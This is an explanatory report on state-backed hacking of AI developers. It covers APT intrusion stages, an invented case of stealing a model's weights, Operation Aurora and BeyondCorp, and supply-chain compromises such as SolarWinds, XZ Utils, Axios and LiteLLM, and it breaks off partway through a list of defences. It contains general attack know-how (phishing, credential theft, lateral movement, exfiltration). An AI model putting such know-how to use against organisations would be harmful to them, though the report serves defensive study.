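# State-backed hacking of AI developers: the campaigns, the routes to model weights, and how security teams learn from them

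## What an advanced persistent threat is and what it would want from an AI developer

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a state, that breaks into a chosen organisation and keeps hidden access to it, often for months or years. Governments use these groups to read correspondence, copy designs and sometimes prepare sabotage. Companies that build large AI models are natural targets because their product is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can run the model.

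A leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but weights have leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of a publicly documented theft is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts were a small group, and outsiders cannot check their accounts.

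### The three parts of the name

NIST, in its glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, gives the definition that US government agencies use. "Advanced" refers to expertise and resources, enough to combine several routes into one target, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. It does not mean that every tool is exotic. (RAND sorts attackers into five classes by capacity and puts the leading state groups in the top two.)

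"Persistent" means the group pursues the same objective repeatedly over a long period, adapts when the defender resists and works to keep its access. A criminal gang that fails to break into one company can usually rob another, but an intelligence service ordered to obtain a particular company's designs has no substitute target, so it tries again.

"Threat" here means an adversary with a purpose, made up of people who work for an employer, rather than a piece of malicious software. According to NIST, the typical purposes are to steal information and to hamper the target's work or get into a position to do so later.

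### How an intrusion proceeds

Few people who run such operations have described them in public. Rob Joyce did in January 2016, while he led Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In his talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), at the USENIX Enigma conference, he divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and removing data. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found nothing really surprising in the talk and wondered why the NSA had let Joyce give it. Joyce kept to general practice and left out classified methods, so the talk is best read as a guide to the routine part of such operations.

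An invented case shows the stages at work. A foreign intelligence service wants the newest model of a developer with a thousand employees.

The intrusion starts with reconnaissance. For several weeks the intruders read employees' public profiles, conference talks and job advertisements, and map which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet. They learn the name of an engineer who maintains the servers that run the model for customers. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) recounted that Joyce's own teams identified the key personnel and the email accounts that mattered. He claimed that in many cases they knew a network better than the people who had designed it.

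The attackers first get in through spear-phishing, a deceptive message written for one chosen person. The message seems to come from a conference organiser and links to a fake login page, which captures the engineer's password and the token that keeps the session open. Both are credentials, which prove a user's identity to a computer system. Training employees to spot such messages helps, but it has limits. Joyce, by then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said in CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce* that an attacker who did a little research and tried several times would get even him to click.

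The token will expire and the engineer may change the password, so the intruders need a way in that depends on neither. They install a small remote-control program on a network appliance that the company's security software does not cover.

Next the intruders need higher privileges, because the engineer's account can restart the serving machines but cannot copy files from them. On a shared drive they find a maintenance script that contains an administrator's password. Joyce listed passwords embedded in scripts and unsegmented networks among the simple faults that let his teams in. *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How to Keep Him Out of Your System* (Zetter, 2016), a Wired report that Packet Storm reposted, explains that hacking groups like the NSA's value administrators' credentials more than executives' because administrators can open so many systems.

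The intruders use that password to begin lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine to others inside the company. Joyce pointed out, according to eWeek, that the first machine is unlikely to hold what they came for. They go from the appliance to the code repository, then to the system that deploys new versions of the model, and finally to the storage that holds the model's files.

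During collection, the intruders find the files they want, along with the configuration and documents that explain them, and gather everything in one place. The last stage is exfiltration, or moving the data out. The intruders encrypt the files, split them and send the pieces to rented servers when the company's own transfers are heavy. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so someone stealing them is far more likely to be detected at this stage than someone stealing a folder of documents.

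The defender could have stopped the attack at several points. A physical security key at login would have made the captured password useless. Someone reading the logs might have noticed an administrator's account opening the model storage for the first time, the kind of anomaly Joyce told companies to treat as a probable compromise.

Nothing in the example required a zero-day, a software flaw exploited before its maker has a fix. Joyce said that state hackers rely on these less than people think, because persistence and focus will get them into any large network. More recent evidence only partly supports him. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimated that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out, and reported that espionage groups favoured network appliances. But attackers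 got in by exploiting a flaw, old or new, in only 32% of the intrusions, so most still began some other way.

### How long intruders stay, and who notices

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median at 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program, lasted 393 days on average. Because standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, a company that discovers a typical spy after four months has already deleted the record of how the spy got in, and may never learn what else the spy took.

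Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside party warned them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, which is normal for extortion but would serve no purpose in espionage. All these figures exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true average dwell time for state groups must be longer. Fortune (2016) quoted Joyce's advice to "consider that you're already penetrated", and Mandiant similarly recommends threat hunting, in which staff search their own systems for intruders that have not set off an alarm.

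### Attribution, and why one group has several names

Investigators attribute an intrusion by comparing its malicious code, control servers, operators' working hours and choice of victims with those of earlier intrusions. They group the cases that match, since a good match suggests that the same people carried them out. Linking those people to a government is a further step that often depends on intercepted messages or informers that only another intelligence service has.

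Hacking groups can also plant false clues. After the 2016 talk, a researcher from the security company Kaspersky asked Joyce about this. According to Zetter's report, Joyce answered that attribution is very hard, that the US government draws on all its sources before it names anyone, and that it cannot reveal everything it knows because the groups are still active. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the case for an attribution on trust. The attribution may be right, but it is still a judgement, made either by a security company with expertise and a product to sell or by a government with its own interests.

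Each security company defines hacking groups mainly by what it sees on its own customers' machines, so one company's group may be half of another's, or overlap with two. The companies also name groups differently. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, uses names ending in Panda for groups it links to China and Chollima for North Korean ones. Mandiant labels a cluster of activity it has not yet categorized with the letters UNC and a number. CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Cozy Bear, Mandiant calls it APT29, and Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard.

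### What an AI developer holds

The weights are the most concentrated asset because they contain the results of the computing power, data and research that went into training. The research also has value apart from any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A company can lock weights in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and employees' heads, and an important one may be short enough to overhear in conversation.

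Training data is less exclusive. RAND notes that developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival could assemble much of it without breaking in. Customer data includes whatever people and businesses have typed or uploaded, and a spy may want it for reasons unrelated to AI. CrowdStrike reports that China-linked groups also seek access to technology companies to reach their customers' systems. Executives' plans, such as release dates, chip purchases and talks with governments, are a traditional target of espionage, and an intruder can get them from a few mailboxes without access to a training cluster.

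### Where the weights are and who can reach them

During training, the cluster of machines regularly saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Checkpoints accumulate in storage attached to the cluster, and researchers take copies to adjust and test. When the company releases the model, every group of machines that answers users must load the weights too. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

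Model weights are more exposed when a model is serving users than when it is being trained. Training clusters tend to be uniform and tightly controlled, whereas serving spreads over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users. The serving copy also stays unchanged across millions of requests, which gives an intruder time. It is also the finished product, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the weights after the last round of training as the likely first target.

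The people who can reach model weights include researchers, the engineers who run the clusters, system administrators and, where the developer rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's staff. Google DeepMind's paper notes that many people end up with access because so many teams contribute to a model, and recommends giving access only to those who need it, for as long as they need it. Most of them never have to read the whole file, so RAND suggests software interfaces that let employees use or adjust a model without being able to copy it. Each account that still has full access creates two risks. Its owner could be an insider (someone who misuses legitimate access), or an outsider could steal the owner's credentials.

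### What a thief gains and still lacks

A thief with the weights can run the model without restriction or monitoring. Running a model costs much less than training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

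The thief still needs chips to run the model, and more of them to serve more users. He also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, although RAND thinks an expert might infer it from the structure of the weights. The files don't include the full method that produced them, so the stolen model loses value as its developer releases better ones.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the theft of weights with the theft of insights. Weights give the thief a capability he can use immediately, without doing any research. Insights help with every later model, but only a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can use them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language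 model they trained afterwards. A state with strong laboratories of its own might therefore prefer the insights, while a group that could never train a leading model would want the weights.

### Who attacks technology companies

China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026, according to CrowdStrike. One of them, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, tried common passwords against accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American. North Korea leads in state-sponsored "hands-on" operations, in which a person types commands inside the victim's network. One North Korean group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47% of these, mostly to earn money for the regime through fraudulent remote jobs. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on operations against the sector, state-sponsored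 or not. The three percentages have different bases, so they can't be added or ranked against each other.

The figures describe technology companies in general, and CrowdStrike does not say how many of the victims develop AI models. Its summary of the findings says that the Chinese operations "appear" to be driven by interest in technology and that AI is "likely" a high-value target. CrowdStrike's press release of 9 June 2026 is much blunter and describes China as stealing AI capabilities that it cannot build fast enough. The cautious wording fits the published evidence better. Neither document gives the number of intrusions behind the 58%, and both rely on what one company sees through its own customers and investigations. A firm with mostly Western customers will also see little of what Western agencies do elsewhere. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive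 cyber operations in 2011.

China denies allegations of this kind. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) notes that China rejected an April 2026 White House memo accusing entities based mainly in China of copying American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. That denial came before CrowdStrike published its figures.

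## Operation Aurora: the 2009 intrusion into Google

Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against Google and at least twenty other large companies. Google detected it in mid-December 2009 and announced it on 12 January 2010. The intruders stole intellectual property from Google, and press reports later said it included source code. Google's code store resembled a modern store of model weights in that it held much of the company's most valuable work in one place, and thousands of engineers could reach it.

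### From a web link to the whole network

*“Aurora” Response Recommendations* (2010) is the best technical account of the attack. Its author, Alex Stamos, was a partner at the consultancy iSEC Partners and investigated the attack with several victims. Stamos wrote that the attackers typically began by persuading an employee, often in an overseas office, to visit a malicious web page. They preferred to make contact through social networks and chat.

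The page exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. According to *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, a January 2010 post by the security company McAfee, a script on the page used the flaw to download a program that installed a remote-access Trojan, hidden software that started whenever the computer did and contacted an outside server. The attackers could then view, create and change files on the machine. Microsoft had no patch yet, but Internet Explorer 8 had a memory protection, on by default, that could block the only known version of the exploit, so a newer browser would probably have protected some of the victims.

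From the first machine, the attackers used stored or local administrator passwords to gain more rights on the company's Windows network. Some of their software waited for a domain administrator, whose account controls the whole network, to connect to the infected machine. It then captured a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the attackers to crack. With that password, they could copy the company's entire password database and try to crack the passwords in it on their own computers.

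Next, the attackers logged in through the victim's virtual private network (VPN), which connects remote employees to the internal network. They used cracked passwords or created a fake user. They now looked like staff working from home and no longer depended on the Trojan. They took source code from some victims and customer data or internal documents from others.

Every victim Stamos worked with had anti-virus software throughout the company, and none of it stopped the intrusion. McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, said in GCN's *How Google attacks changed the security game* (2010) that the attackers had built the malware separately for each company his team examined. This is one likely reason the software failed, since a scanner looking for known files would have found no match. Neither man thought the techniques were especially new. Stamos was more struck by the attackers'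 patience, which fits Joyce's later claim that persistence gets state hackers into most networks.

### What Google confirmed and what the press reported

Google confirmed fairly little in its announcement, *A new approach to China* (2010). It said that intellectual property had been stolen, but not what was taken. It believed that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed. They had apparently reached two accounts and seen only subject lines and account details such as the creation date. Google also disclosed that, separately from Aurora, outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of other human rights advocates, which it blamed on phishing or malware on the users' own computers.

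Most other details come from a New York Times report of April 2010, which relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation. As The Register's *Cyberattack lifted Google password system code, says report* (2010) retold it, the intrusion began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked on a link. The attackers went from the employee's computer to the machines of a group of developers at the California headquarters, and then to a repository holding the code for Gaia, the system that handled logins for almost all of Google's services. They seemed to know the Gaia developers' names and had access to Moma, an internal directory of who worked on what. They sent the code to machines at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, and from there to an unknown destination. They do not appear to have taken users' passwords.

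These details match the pattern that Stamos saw elsewhere, which makes them plausible, but they rest on a single source. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, the same Times report described evidence that intruders had been inside some of the other companies for a couple of years. It is unclear how long they were inside Google. A much later page from Google's security business dates the attacks to June 2009, which would be about six months before detection, but the 2010 announcement gave no starting date.

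### How many victims, and whose attack

Google said in January 2010 that the attackers had "similarly targeted" at least twenty other companies, in sectors from finance to chemicals. A month later Stamos wrote that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that over a hundred might have been targets, though he could not tell how closely the attackers in those cases were related to Google's. Kurtz spoke of 30 other companies, and CRN's *RSA*, a report on a talk he gave with a colleague, gives more than 30. Later totals include Google. Fordham University (2022), reporting a speech by a Google executive, gives "more than two dozen", and CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a software industry body's catalogue of attacks, gives more than 34 organisations. Some of these figures cover targets and others cover companies that Google warned, so they do not necessarily conflict. None shows how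 many companies lost data. Kurtz said many victims learned of the intrusion only when Google told them.

Google said that the attack had originated in China, which is weaker than saying the Chinese state ordered it. Kurtz noted that the operators worked something like office hours, but he doubted that anyone would ever know for certain who they were. Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated* summarised a forensic report that traced part of the code to a Chinese origin but gave money as the likely motive. Sophos' *Operation Aurora* placed the attack in a series of espionage campaigns from China going back at least five years. By 2022 Google was calling Aurora a nation-state attack. That may well be right, but the public evidence is circumstantial.

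### Why the attackers wanted source code

A thief can search source code for flaws to use against the product's customers, or copy parts of it into a competing product. A thief who can also change the code can plant a back door that the victim then ships to its users. The code for Gaia, Google's login system, would have been useful to someone who wanted to read activists' email, because a flaw in it might open any account. This would connect the reported theft with the goal Google confirmed, although the link is an inference.

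McAfee's researchers examined Perforce, the commercial program Google used to manage its code, and found it easy to attack. It sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts, the trade magazine CIO reported. Kurtz added that most companies kept few logs of who opened their code. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a trial version with the security features off, and had not shown that the flaws played any part in the attacks. CNCF's later entry still calls the flaws the most likely way in.

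Stamos's explanation is better supported, since he had worked with victims. He told CIO that the attackers did not need to break into the code systems, because they controlled the computers of engineers who already had access. Most engineers could open far more than their work required. At Google, about 8,000 engineers had access to a Perforce server holding roughly 600 gigabytes.

A store of model checkpoints has the same weakness if many researchers can copy from it and nobody reads the logs. An attacker could again use a staff directory to find the people who maintain the files and take over their machines. But getting the data out would be harder, because a thief needs the whole model, which takes up terabytes, whereas someone after Google's login system needed only a small part of those 600 gigabytes.

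Access to model weights is also easier to restrict than access to source code, because programmers have to read and edit code, while many researchers could work with weights through the kind of interface that RAND suggests. But stolen weights are useful immediately, while even skilled people need time to exploit stolen code. Source code is more comparable to algorithmic insights than to weights, because engineers write training methods as code.

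### BeyondCorp

Like most companies, Google had long trusted its internal network. Employees at their desks could open internal applications directly, and those at home joined the same network by VPN. In Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018), Max Saltonstall, a technical director at Google, compared this arrangement to a castle where someone who gets past the wall meets no further defence.

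BeyondCorp, the system that replaced it, gives a computer no privileges for being inside the office. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, illustrated it with an engineer who opens Google's code-review application on a company laptop, perhaps in an airport:

1. The request goes to an access proxy, a server on the public internet that stands in front of the application. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as one particular machine in Google's inventory.
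2. The proxy does not yet know who is using the laptop, so it redirects the engineer to a login page. She enters her password and a second proof of identity, and receives a short-lived token.
3. An access-control engine checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop and considers it in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to the application. If one fails, it refuses.

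The engine repeats these checks on every request, including those made from Google's headquarters. Trust levels can fall at any time. Saltonstall explained that when a critical security update comes out, a laptop without it cannot reach the highest level and loses access to the most sensitive systems until its owner installs the update.

BeyondCorp would have interrupted several of Aurora's steps. An attacker with a cracked password would also have needed a second proof of identity and a registered machine. An infected computer in an overseas office could not have reached the code just by being on the same network. The design is much weaker against an intruder who controls an authorised engineer's laptop, which is how Stamos believed the attackers had reached the code. A zero-day makes this worse because it can compromise a fully updated laptop, which will still pass the device checks. BeyondCorp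 also does not stop authorised employees from stealing, as a Google engineer later did with AI secrets. In both cases, the company has to limit what each account can open.

Google moved a device to the new network only after more than 99.9% of its traffic had complied with the new rules for 30 days and the device had then completed a 30-day trial with the rules in force. Heather Adkins, who led Google's detection and response teams, said in *Q&A* (Naraine, 2021) that the whole transition took ten years, partly because Google had to invent much of the technology. She thought a new company could have the same protection from the start, so it should be cheaper for a young AI developer than it was for Google.

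### The threat-tracking team and the responders' lessons

Google also has a standing team, the Threat Analysis Group, that follows state-backed attackers. According to a timeline attributed to Google, the team was created after Aurora, apparently in 2010, to detect, analyse and disrupt government-backed and serious criminal threats. DV Hardware, a small news site quoting a New York Times account, reported that after the attack Google hired experts from the NSA and Silicon Valley and built a group on a par with those of leading intelligence agencies. By 2022 the Threat Analysis Group was tracking more than 270 government-backed groups, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022). A permanent team can compare a new intrusion with years of earlier ones, which is harder for a company that calls in consultants after each incident.

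Adkins drew two lessons from Aurora in the webinar that Security Boulevard covered. Google's openness had made it easier for later victims to come forward, and security needed long-term work rather than quick fixes. In her interview with Naraine, she gave more specific advice about organising security work, though she did not tie it to Aurora. She assumed that some employees would always click on bad links, so she wanted her teams to contain an intruder on the first machine and rebuild that machine within a couple of hours. She also wanted specialists to build automatic protections instead of spending their days checking code line by line. In an interview with Cybersecurity Ventures, she admitted that Google's early leaders, herself included, were "not ready", and recommended teams that expect to fail and whose members solve problems in different ways.

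Drawing on the attacks, Stamos advised companies to build a security operations team, separate from the people who design and audit systems, with its own access to production machines and logs. He argued that collecting logs was useless without staff to read them. He also doubted that most Fortune 500 companies could assemble the range of skills needed to defend against such attackers. AI developers now compete to hire people with those skills.

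### How much of this began with Aurora

In *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, which introduced a documentary series in 2022, Google said Aurora led to a "complete overhaul" of its security team, strategy and technology, with billions of dollars of new investment. Walker (2022), a speech by Google's president of global affairs, presented the attack as a story about "how we got it wrong". Google sells security products, and both accounts were public relations as well as history.

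The evidence that Aurora prompted Google's BeyondCorp project is mixed. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page on a website about the system, traces the project to Aurora, but it refers to Google in the third person, so Google may not have written it. Google Cloud (2021) dates the project to 2009, and Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates it to 2010. If the project began in 2009, Aurora could have prompted it only in the last two weeks of the year, after Google detected the attack.

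Google's engineers usually gave reasons other than Aurora for adopting BeyondCorp. In *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) wrote that by 2011 the old model was failing because employees worked remotely, contractors needed only partial access and some services had moved to outside clouds. They also mentioned that infected devices regularly came inside the perimeter. Ward and Beyer never named Aurora, but they wrote that Google's experience had shown trust in an internal network to be misplaced. Similar ideas were circulating outside Google. Virtru, a security vendor, names an industry group called the Jericho Forum and the analyst John Kindervag as other possible inspirations.

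Engineers may have had good reasons to leave a breach out of a technical paper, so the omission is weak evidence against a connection. Most likely, remote work and cloud services already required a new design, and Aurora made executives more willing to pay for it. Tishbi and colleagues list early support from leadership first among their lessons. The Threat Analysis Group has a stronger link to the attack, because it focuses on state-backed hackers and the accounts of its origin agree. Google's security team existed before Aurora, although Security Boulevard suggests it was formed afterward. Google's *Decrypted* (2020) calls Adkins an 18-year veteran of that team, so she had been on it for about seven years when the attackers arrived.

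## Attacks through software suppliers, from SolarWinds to the Axios package

Planting a back door in a company's product is one form of supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target by compromising software, hardware or a service that the target trusts. One break-in at a supplier can give the attacker access to thousands of organisations, including some with much better security than the supplier.

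Programmers assemble most modern software from packages, ready-made code that other people publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages depend on other packages, so an engineer who installs one often gets dozens more written by strangers. In September 2025, attackers used a fake npm login page to capture one developer's password and one-time code. They then used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week, according to Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025). The code only diverted cryptocurrency payments, and the attack seems to have ended quickly, but a spy with access to the account could have distributed malicious code just as widely.

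### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to the company's timeline, intruders were in its systems by September 2019. That autumn they added harmless code to Orion as a test, and in February 2020 they inserted a back door.

The attackers left SolarWinds' stored source code alone, since a programmer might have noticed a change there. CrowdStrike, which investigated for SolarWinds, described their method in January 2021. The attackers had put a program on the build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. It waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing the back door, and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds then signed the update, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine. A digital signature proves that a file comes from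 the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it can't prove that the file was clean at that point.

SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, which it began distributing in March 2020. The back door stayed inactive on each network for up to two weeks, then looked up an internet address that contained the name of the victim's internal network in coded form. The attackers could tell from these lookups who had installed the update, and choose whom to pursue. They installed more tools on the chosen networks and began working by hand, and they shut down the back door on many of the others. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is well under 1% of the recipients. Being selective also helped the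 attackers stay hidden, because each further intrusion would have increased the chance of detection.

One of their chosen targets was FireEye, the security company that later renamed itself Mandiant. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the discovery on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. While checking a login, the security team saw that an employee had two phones registered for two-factor authentication. The employee said the second phone was not theirs. Investigators traced the intrusion to FireEye's Orion server, took the update apart and found the back door. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after customers began receiving the update. By then the attackers had stolen the tools FireEye's red team used to test clients' defences.

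In April 2021, the US government blamed the SolarWinds attack on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Russia denied responsibility. The SVR's hacking group, APT29, later broke into Microsoft.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. For years one programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful fixes. The next year, other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else take over. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. The complaints look like part of the same operation, though nobody has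 proved it.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a back door. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test files. The script that unpacked it was in the release archive that Linux distributors download, but not in the public repository where other programmers read the code. On some systems, the SSH server program, which administrators use to control machines remotely, loads part of XZ Utils. The back door let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without an account.

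Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while measuring a database's performance. He noticed that SSH logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux. If the back door had run faster, it might well have gone into the stable versions that companies put on their servers.

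Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The two years of patient work and the quality of the code suggest a well-funded team, and many researchers suspect a state. But they are inferring this from how the attacker worked. The name and time zone attached to the contributions are weak evidence, because anyone can choose them.

### Axios

Axios is a popular JavaScript package for sending web requests. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions, which were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's analysis of the attack, reports that the two affected release lines normally had over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week.

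The attacker added one new dependency to Axios, whose installation script npm runs automatically. The script identified the operating system, downloaded a back door for that system and then tried to delete its own traces. The back door contacted its control server every 60 seconds and could list files and run further programs.

Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The back door was an updated version of one the group had used before, with the same unusual identifying text in its network traffic, and the control server had connections to a VPN node used in the group's earlier operations. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, spoke slightly more cautiously to The Hacker News (2026), calling the attacker a "suspected North Korean threat actor". The shared malware is fairly strong evidence of who carried out the attack, but weaker evidence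 of who ordered it.

OpenAI was among those that installed the malicious package. It disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded and run the package. That process had access to the certificate that proves a Mac application comes from OpenAI. An attacker with the certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained it, partly because of the order in which the process ran its steps, but replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their applications. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation, but only OpenAI's summary is public.

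### LiteLLM and the AI industry's suppliers

A week before the Axios attack, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a package much more closely tied to the AI industry. It lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through a single interface, so a machine that runs it often holds keys to several AI services. On 24 March 2026 two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers.

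The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built a release, and the Python advisory reposted by Openwall (2026) links the upload of the malicious versions to a token exposed through Trivy. An outsider found the malware through a side effect, as Freund had with XZ Utils. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started new copies of itself until a researcher's computer ran out of memory.

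Investigators blame both compromises on TeamPCP, a criminal group that no public evidence links to work for a state. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes how the group planted malware in one programming tool, stole credentials from the developers who installed it, and used those to plant malware in the developers' own tools. Australian police charged two alleged members in August 2026. They estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and yielded over 500,000 credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido quoted in that article, thought the group was not especially sophisticated, which suggests that a capable intelligence service could do at least as much. Datadog Security Labs (2026)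 judged with "reasonable confidence" that the Axios attack was a separate campaign.

The LiteLLM compromise reached a supplier of AI training data. Mercor, which recruits people to produce data for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, The Slop News reported. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The claim is unverified, and Mercor would not say whether anyone had accessed customer data. Wired, in an article reposted as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Meta had suspended work with Mercor. Benzinga reported that OpenAI had not suspended its work but was investigating how the breach might have affected its own datasets. Instructions for producing training data can reveal how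 a developer trains its models, so a breach at a supplier like Mercor might expose the methods of several competing developers at once.

There is less evidence that the LiteLLM malware got inside a leading AI developer. The security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Finding a company's domain in the archive does not by itself show that anyone broke into that company.

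In May 2026, another attack in the same series did reach developers' systems and products. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it poisoned over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official package of the French AI developer Mistral. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had infected two employees' devices and taken "limited credential material" from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again.

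Google limited some of the damage. One of its analysts had spent months winning a hacker's trust under a false identity and was added to TeamPCP's private chat. He found a server full of stolen credentials, and Google sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers so that they could cancel the credentials. This comes from 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian report based on one by Ars Technica.

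### Why AI developers are exposed

AI developers use a lot of open-source software to train and serve their models, and many of their engineers install new packages every week. A malicious package runs with the access of whoever installed it, so on a researcher's machine it may be able to read credentials for the storage that holds model checkpoints. If the package is on npm for only three hours, attackers don't have time to copy terabytes of weights through a back door, but they can steal a credential to use later. None of the companies affected in 2026 has reported losing weights.

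Build systems are another weak point because they have to download outside code and often hold signing keys and passwords for publishing software. A malicious package can therefore end up on the same system as the credentials attackers want most, as happened in OpenAI's signing process.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, add to the risk because they can install packages mid-task with the engineer's access rights, often without the engineer checking each one. The March malware was discovered when LiteLLM crashed inside Cursor, an AI code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks could have installed the package automatically as a dependency, so some victims may not have known they had it. Agents also have their own credentials, and malware in a later LiteLLM release searched for the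 login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

### Defences and what each would have stopped

**Pinned versions.** Developers pin a dependency by naming the exact version to install, so that the build does not automatically fetch a newer one. The safest way is to specify a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. Names and labels are less safe because someone can point them at different code. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reported that the attackers redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on one Trivy component to malicious code. LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy without checking its fingerprint, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. OpenAI blamed a movable tag for its Axios exposure. Pinning would probably have protected both companies, and it did protect users of LiteLLM's official container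 image, which had pinned dependencies. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers once they decided to install the update.

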